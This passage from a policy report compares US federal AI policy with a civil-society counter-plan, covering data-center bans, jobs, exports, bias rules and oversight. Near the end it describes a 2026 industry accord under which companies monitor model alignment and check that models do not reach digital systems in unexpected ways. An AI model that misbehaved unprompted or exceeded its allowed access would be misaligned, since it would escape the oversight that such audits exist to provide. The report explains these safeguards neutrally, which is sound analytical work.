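A project with an exclusion or a federal loan must still meet a city's zoning rules, and in 2026 opponents concentrated on local government. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports Ballotpedia's count of at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers across 13 states that year. Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, and in 46 they chose tighter controls or rejected a proposal that would have encouraged building. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) calls Ohio the epicenter of the movement.

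This lopsided result doesn't measure national opinion, because a data center is most likely to end up on the ballot where people have already organized against one. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to years of work by Black environmental organizers. That is good evidence of what worried voters, but it doesn't show how much data centers had added to their bills. Measuring that would require separating the effect of data centers from fuel prices, storm damage and the cost of replacing old equipment.

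A proposed 18-month pause on large data centers failed in the Memphis city council on a 6–6 tie, but on 20 October the council passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5. Greenwood says the city's draft law cites heavy electricity demand, backup generators, water use, noise and air quality. Pearson had raised these concerns at the launch fifteen months earlier.

Other cities went further. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously to extend its pause to the end of June 2027. Boise, Idaho, stopped development of "mega data centers" a week after the election, although it had no applications for one. The administration can partly get around such decisions by using federal land, where local zoning usually has little force.

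### Jobs

America's AI Action Plan promises a "worker-first AI agenda", and most of the measures under that heading are about training and research. The Labor Department is to use spare discretionary money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and to show states how to use their layoff-response funds to train workers at risk of losing their jobs. The Treasury is to clarify when employers can pay for AI training tax-free. Federal statistical agencies are to use data they already collect to study AI's effects on hiring, job losses and wages, and a planned research hub on AI and employment would publish regular analyses.

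America's AI Action Plan has a separate set of actions to train the people who build and run AI infrastructure, such as electricians and heating and cooling technicians. These include expanding registered apprenticeships, which combine paid work with instruction, and creating programs to interest middle and high school students in these trades. Employers have a large role in designing the training. Unions aren't named in these actions, though "other workforce stakeholders" may include them.

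The coalition statement asks for "good, stable jobs" but doesn't define them. Workers' control over how employers use AI appears in the release's background section, not in the joint text. National Nurses United, speaking for itself, said it supports AI that improves care and opposes AI that industry uses to cut labor costs.

If a hospital wanted software to do part of its nurses' work, a nurse who lost her job could get retraining under the official plan, and the government might count the loss in a study. Under the principle in the release, she and her colleagues would have a say before the hospital bought the software. A government could do both. But retraining only helps if there are good jobs to retrain for, and by planning more research, the administration admitted that nobody knew how many there would be.

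The building boom also divides workers' interests. Electricians gain from new data centers, at least until construction ends. The list of groups that launched the People's AI Action Plan includes service, teaching and writers' unions but no construction union.

### Selling the whole stack abroad

The Trump administration's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which is Executive Order 14320, created a Commerce Department program for groups of companies. Each group, or consortium, had to propose a "full-stack" package with five parts:

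1. computer hardware, data storage, cloud services and networking;
2. systems for preparing and labeling data;
3. AI models;
4. security measures;
5. applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming.

The companies also had to name their target countries, explain who would build, own and run the data centers, and list the federal help they wanted. Their proposals had to comply with US export controls.

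The government can support the packages it selects with direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, which covers losses from events such as a foreign government seizing a data center. The companies and their customers get most of the benefit if a deal goes well, but taxpayers may take part of the loss if it fails. The administration argues that taxpayers gain indirectly, because countries that build on American technology will not depend on Chinese suppliers.

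The coalition statement doesn't address exports. Public Citizen, in its own statement, accused the administration of putting "corporate profits and geopolitical posturing" above safety, but it was criticizing the whole plan. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), who are outside the coalition, made a more specific objection in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They warned that the program could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway, in which case the public would take on risk without any increase in exports.

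The news agency IANS (2026) reports in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* that companies had sent the program 78 applications by July 2026, three times what officials expected. Officials also worried that they had too few staff to handle the work. This demand doesn't show that Winter-Levy and Tawil are wrong, though, since a company has every reason to apply for cheap federal finance whether or not it needs it.

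The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia in the renamed American SI Exports Program on 16 November 2026. (The administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.) Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that US diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the consortia's packages. Packages that buyers choose get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A referral does not guarantee a loan, and any federal help is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026). From 30 November companies could also apply for help with single deals, without offering the full stack. This makes the program more useful to smaller companies but weakens the argument that buyers will adopt an entire American system.

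The administration was also approving chip sales country by country. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) covers exports worth tens of billions of dollars.

In the same month it tightened some controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds restrictions on chip exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a group of restricted countries that includes China. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need that license if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data center in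 Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

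## What does each document count as a risk, and who is to check AI systems?

The administration restricts chip exports because it thinks advanced AI is dangerous in the wrong hands. Most of the risks in America's AI Action Plan likewise involve a foreign government, hacker or terrorist using AI to attack the United States. The coalition behind the People's AI Action Plan worries more about how American employers, police forces and hospitals use AI every day.

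### Weapons, hackers and foreign models

In AGORA's copy of the official plan, the administration warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It names several other risks in separate passages, each with its own remedy:

| Risk | Main remedy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | CAISI tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems | CAISI; developers choose whether to take part |
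| Back doors, censorship and propaganda in foreign models | CAISI evaluations, some of them public | CAISI |
| Faked evidence in court | A forensic guideline, a voluntary benchmark and advice on evidence standards | Federal agencies |
| Model behavior that developers can't explain | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Federal research agencies |
| AI failures in critical services | New AI sections in federal incident-response playbooks | Federal agencies |
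| Pathogens made from synthetic DNA | Screening of orders and customers | Institutions with federal research funding |

Only the screening rule would bind anyone outside the federal government, and it would apply to buyers of synthetic DNA. Laboratories usually order DNA from a synthesis company, which can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Any institution with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that do both, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on the institution's word. A private company without such funding could still order from a supplier that runs neither check.

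CAISI's tests of American models depend on the developers' consent. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the tests to the Biden administration and explains that they take place before release, under voluntary agreements, and focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. If the testers find that a new model gives a novice useful instructions for making a toxin, they can warn the developer and other agencies, but nothing in the plan lets them delay the release.

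America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It proposes a research program under DARPA, the military's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack. The plan says this is needed because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense "or other applications where lives are at stake". Those would include hospitals, so the nurses in the coalition have an interest in this research too.

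NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has followed up on incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, a broader scope than the plan's concern with critical services. But it mostly identifies future work, such as updating NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents. On 24 November the agency released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. "Uplift" usually means how much more a person can do with AI than without it, so measuring it can show whether a model makes an attack easier.

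### Harm from everyday use

The coalition statement names few specific dangers beyond those to children's safety online and from tech monopolies. The background section of AI Now Institute's launch release gives more detail, accusing companies of pushing unsafe AI into schools, workplaces, hospitals and "our children's screens". The release also describes immigration and policing as coercive settings where people's rights are routinely violated.

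In most of these settings, the person harmed by a mistake did not choose the system. For example, a police department might buy a facial recognition tool that misidentifies a man, who then spends the night in jail. Myers West and Kak described this in the release as AI "used on us, not by us". Their remedy of letting affected people decide, or refuse a system altogether, follows from this.

One signatory, Color Of Change, was more specific about the law it wanted. In a statement included in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), its representative Portia Allen-Kyle asked Congress for mandatory bias audits, community consent to technology infrastructure, and real penalties for discriminatory AI. She also said that lending algorithms reject 80% of qualified Black applicants. That rate is implausibly high and may be a garbled comparison with white applicants.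 The case for audits doesn't depend on this figure, though, since lenders or regulators would use an audit to find the correct one.

The coalition statement does not mention weapons or the loss of human control over AI. "Security for all" could cover both, but the groups don't explain the phrase. This is a serious gap, because their remedy, letting communities decline to use AI, works badly against such risks. It can protect a school's pupils from a chatbot's mistakes, but not a town's residents from a virus that someone else engineered with an AI model's help.

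The official plan has the opposite gap. CAISI could test a model thoroughly for weapons risks without learning whether a hospital should let it decide which patients see a nurse first. The plan has no measures on AI in American policing or immigration enforcement, and it mentions facial recognition only in a complaint that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for it.

### What Executive Order 14319 requires

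The administration did address fairness, but as a problem of political bias in chatbots. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agency heads to buy only those large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
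- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

A vendor can meet the neutrality principle's demand for openness by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's question), its specifications, its evaluations or similar documents. Trump told OMB to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The order does not offer this disclosure option for the truth-seeking principle.

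The order covers only federal purchases. It does not restrict which chatbots companies sell to the public, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private marketplace. A vendor that breaks its federal contract gets a reasonable period to fix the problem, so one slanted answer is unlikely to end a contract. If the agency then terminates the contract for noncompliance, the vendor must pay the decommissioning costs, which could be large if its model runs throughout the agency's software.

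OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, turned these principles into paperwork. Agencies must ask vendors for at least four things:

1. an acceptable use policy;
2. a summary document on the model, the system or the data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores;
3. guides for users;
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

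Agencies can ask for more if the planned use calls for it. They might request the results of tests that compare a model's answers to paired political questions, or a list of changes the developer made to comply with laws other than US federal ones, such as Colorado's.

OMB did not set a score that a model must reach. Large developers already publish much of the required material, so they can easily meet the rules on paper, and much will depend on how officials handle complaints. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the guidance reads more like the government's treatment of high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appears only in the order's name. OMB restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", although Sacks had said DEI was the order's main target.

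The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where they can. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy issued a letter implementing the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

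### Whose bias?

Trump's order describes DEI as including the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Those pictures were inaccurate, and nothing in the coalition's texts defends them. But the order also counts concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI. Whether lenders or employers still treat people differently by race, and how, is partly a factual question. Under the order's truth-seeking principle, that question should be left to the evidence, but the order's opening section already treats these concepts as ideology.

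In hiring, each side can see the other's idea of fairness as a bias. Suppose an agency's software, trained on past decisions, recommends interviews for 60 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. A civil rights group would probably see the gap as a sign of bias and ask the developer to correct it. An official who accepts the order's reasoning might say that the software reflects the applicants' records, and that changing its scores to close the gap would itself discriminate by race. Some corrections should satisfy both, such as removing a factor that predicts who got hired in the past but not who did the job well, though setting different cutoffs for different races would not.

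The order's examples of bias are all of left-wing bias. In Iyer's collection, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed to an example of right-wing bias, in which xAI's chatbot Grok had written that the company "tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, but if it were true, such training could violate the neutrality principle just as a left-wing slant would.

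The same dispute extends to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and managing AI risks. America's AI Action Plan tells NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a signatory of the People's AI Action Plan, objected that there was no reason to weaken the framework by deleting "some of the real risks that AI poses".

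How much the framework would change depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the qualities of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, security and privacy. That passage could survive, because managing bias isn't the same as promoting diversity. Passages on equity and sustainability look more vulnerable. In August 2026, more than a year after the plan's release, NIST still described the revised version as in progress. The framework is voluntary, so companies can keep using the 2023 text even after the revision is published.

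### Free speech and the government as customer

Jain also said that the government should not act as "a Ministry of AI Truth". Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group outside the coalition, made a similar argument based on the First Amendment, which protects people's right to receive information and usually also the choices of the people who shape what a model writes. Walsh argued that the government therefore can no more dictate the ideas in AI outputs than those in newspapers.

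The administration's best reply is that it is only choosing what to buy. A government agency that wants a chatbot for its tax helpline can insist on accurate, nonpartisan answers, just as it can insist that its own staff give them. Walsh accepted most of this, but said the government can't use its purchasing power to punish a company for offering other customers a service that expresses different ideas.

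The plan says the government should contract only with *developers* who ensure that their systems are objective, which could shut out a company because of a chatbot it sells to the public, whereas the order applies the principles to the *models* the government buys. Under the order, a company could sell agencies a version with one system prompt and the public a version with another. This answers much of Walsh's objection, provided officials keep to the order's text. A company that depends on federal contracts may still change both versions as a precaution.

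### Where signatories and the administration agreed

In the statement, Jain also praised the official plan's promotion of open-source and open-weight models, its support for AI evaluations and its greater focus on security. The plan favours open models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider. That argument fits the coalition's complaint about monopolies.

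Public Knowledge, another signatory, praised the Trump administration's plan less. Nicholas Garcia, its senior policy counsel, called the plan "starkly divided between political posturing and serious science" and found its solutions on training data, computing power and research talent severely lacking. Neither group was speaking for the coalition.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is not on the launch list of the People's AI Action Plan, gave perhaps the fairest short description of the administration's plan. He said it increased oversight of AI systems while keeping a hands-off approach to "hard and fast regulations". Two later White House measures also fit that description.

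### The June order and the September accord

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

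Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". For example, if a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 May, officials could start testing it around 1 April, and the general public might get it later than the banks. The order does not allow this section to be used to require a license or approval for new models.

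The order is narrower than the plan in one way, because its threshold depends only on hacking ability and not on biological or chemical weapons. But it also directs federal officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kinds of institutions the coalition cares about, get cybersecurity tools, including access to the covered models where appropriate.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but the White House now lists xAI's parent, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The controls are voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding"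 voluntary controls*.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Under the schedule reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

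The controls cover more than misuse by criminals or foreign governments. They should also monitor models' alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are thus promising to watch for AI that misbehaves without being told to, a risk the coalition statement does not mention.

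Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reported similar criticism of "self-policing" on the day of the signing. The charge is a little less accurate because the auditor is from outside the company, but each company hires its own. A voluntary pledge also falls short of the "rules and accountability" that J.B. Branch of Public Citizen had asked for at the coalition's launch in 2025.

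The two measures narrow the gap on whether companies' own safety checks are enough, but they don't change the affected public's role, because the new checkers are intelligence officials, auditors and company directors. If a school district buys a tutoring program built on one of these models, an auditor may have checked that the model doesn't break into other computer systems, but parents will have a say in whether their children use the program only if the district or the state gives them one.
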